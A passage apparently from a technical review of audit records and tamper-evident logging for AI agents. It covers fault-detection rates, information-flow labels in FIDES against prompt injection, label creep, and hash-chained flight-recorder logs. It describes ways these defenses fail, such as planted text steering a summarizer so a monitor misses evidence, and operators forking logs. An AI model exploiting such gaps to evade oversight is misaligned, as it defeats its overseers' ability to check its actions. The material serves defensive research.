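| Transfer records, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log raised so many false alarms because it did not record approvals, which made permitted actions look unauthorized.

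The deterministic checks missed 10 of the 120 faults. In all 10, compaction had reworded or dropped a rule without removing a name or number. The model check caught 8 of them. The evidence for its added benefit therefore comes from only 10 cases, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured its cost or its detection rate on real failures.

The overall rates also depend on the mix of faults. Deterministic checks caught half of the compaction faults and all the others. If compaction caused 60% of the faults in a real system, the checks would catch 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100%, or 70%, instead of 91.7%.

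A more serious limitation is that the authors chose faults their records were designed to expose. They also removed groups of fields to see how many faulty steps they could still identify:

| Fields removed | Faulty step identified | Cases lost, out of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Links between pieces of text | 48.3% | 60 |
| Approval and cache identifiers | 65.0% | 40 |
| Differences before and after a rewrite | 83.3% | 18 |

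The losses add up to 118, so each fault seems to have depended on one group of fields. Real failures are unlikely to divide so cleanly. The test shows that the records work as intended on anticipated faults and that the two simpler logs lack the necessary information. It does not show what share of real failures the records would catch.

Even with no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 runs that included 10 faulty ones would produce about 30 false alarms and 10 real ones.

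The deterministic work takes little time. Its median was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. These times exclude the extra model calls for checking rules and assigning labels. A record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for the full text. Archiving screenshots for a run of that length would take hundreds of megabytes or more.

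### Labels that spread and labels that disappear

Trust labels come from *information flow control*, a security method that attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along to whatever anyone derives from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. One label states whether data is trusted or untrusted, and another states who may read it. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

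ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

where ⊔ stands for the combination that is at least as restrictive as both. Text based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies fixed rules before each tool call, such as forbidding a payment if untrusted text influenced the agent's decision to make it. A single untrusted tool result would make the whole conversation untrusted, so FIDES stores the result in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading it. If the agent needs to know what the text contains, a separate model without tools reads it and can return an answer as limited as "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

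Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the rules, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES, after the researchers excluded cases that, in their judgment, AgentDojo had miscounted. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
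|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness, except in travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's success rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which an operator who doesn't know the attacks in advance cannot do. Costa and colleagues also note that planted text can still manipulate the separate model, for example into writing an empty summary. That would not trigger a forbidden action, but a monitor that relied on the summary could miss evidence.

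Under the combination rule, one untrusted message makes the whole summary untrusted. If 2% of messages are untrusted, independently of one another, a summary of 50 messages has only a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of staying trusted. Security researchers call this spread of restrictive labels *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of agents that share tasks. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly instead of through intermediaries, and when only certain agents used the sensitive tools. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, partly because they assumed that nothing can ever lower a label.

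Dropping labels causes the opposite error, in which a stranger's claim looks like the user's own statement. One compromise is to keep only the labels of inputs that the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) uses the model's attention to estimate which inputs those are, with a threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. But if a label has an independent 1% chance of disappearing at each step, it survives 30 steps only 74% of the time. The 1% figure also assumes that new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold, and attackers have an incentive to write unusual ones.

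A person can also decide that some untrusted data is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added this option to FIDES and made the agent aware of the labels and rules. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The new agent completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the endorsement also allows every action based on that instruction.

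### Protecting the log from its operator

Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness and the model server are honest and that the operator cannot rewrite the log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) deal with an intruder or operator who later wants to change the log. For each action, their system records what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, who approved the action, what ran, what changed, which sources and software the agent used, and who delegated the task.

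The system links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100. For each batch it builds a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes whose top hash depends on every record below it. If *M*ₜ is the top hash of batch *t*, the system computes

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where ‖ joins the two values, and publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain. Anyone who receives a record and a few hashes from the tree can then verify that the record belongs to the published batch.

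Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events to test what each layer detects. By itself, the hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry exists to reveal them. The trees caught those changes too. In a *fork*, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so only publication exposed the fork.

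Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Publishing the records on a low-cost blockchain in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, but at one event per second it would leave up to 100 seconds of history unprotected. Batches of 10 would reduce this to 10 seconds and raise the cost to about $23.

The fixed fields also make searching easier. In one constructed incident, searching the text of an ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the right field returned just that match. A monitor could benefit in the same way, but the researchers wrote both the incident and the searches.

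The two designs complement each other. The Flight Recorder can expose later changes by a dishonest operator, but as Shah and Kathrotia point out, it does not record compaction, memory merging or the server's cache. Neither design can guarantee that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that entries written after an intruder takes over the machine cannot be trusted.

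*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. The crew may be careful and honest, but a flight recorder comes from an independent manufacturer, who seals it. The paper proposes adding a measurement from secure hardware to show which software wrote the log. That would make it harder to secretly replace the logging software, but the log could still contain false statements.

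### An intact record of a wrong answer

A hash shows that text has not changed since the harness recorded it, but neither a hash nor the signature on a memory can show that the text is true.

A record can also be intact but out of date. For example, a saved copy of a company rule still passes every hash check after the company replaces the rule. In the notation of the first section, a record can prove that *v* is the value somebody saved at time *s*, and perhaps that *v* = *f*(*x*, *w*ₛ), but not that *f*(*x*, *w*ₛ) = *f*(*x*, *w*ₜ), because that depends on what has happened in the world since *s*.

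Audit records can help reviewers find errors in saved state. They list the source and time of each saved result, and the harness can use them to select what to recheck before relying on it. When someone finds that a source was wrong, they can follow the record's links to the summaries, memories and actions that used it.

The same format could cover a monitor's own saved results. If each verdict's record listed the rubric's hash as an input, an analyst could find the transcripts that a judge had graded under an old rubric and regrade them.
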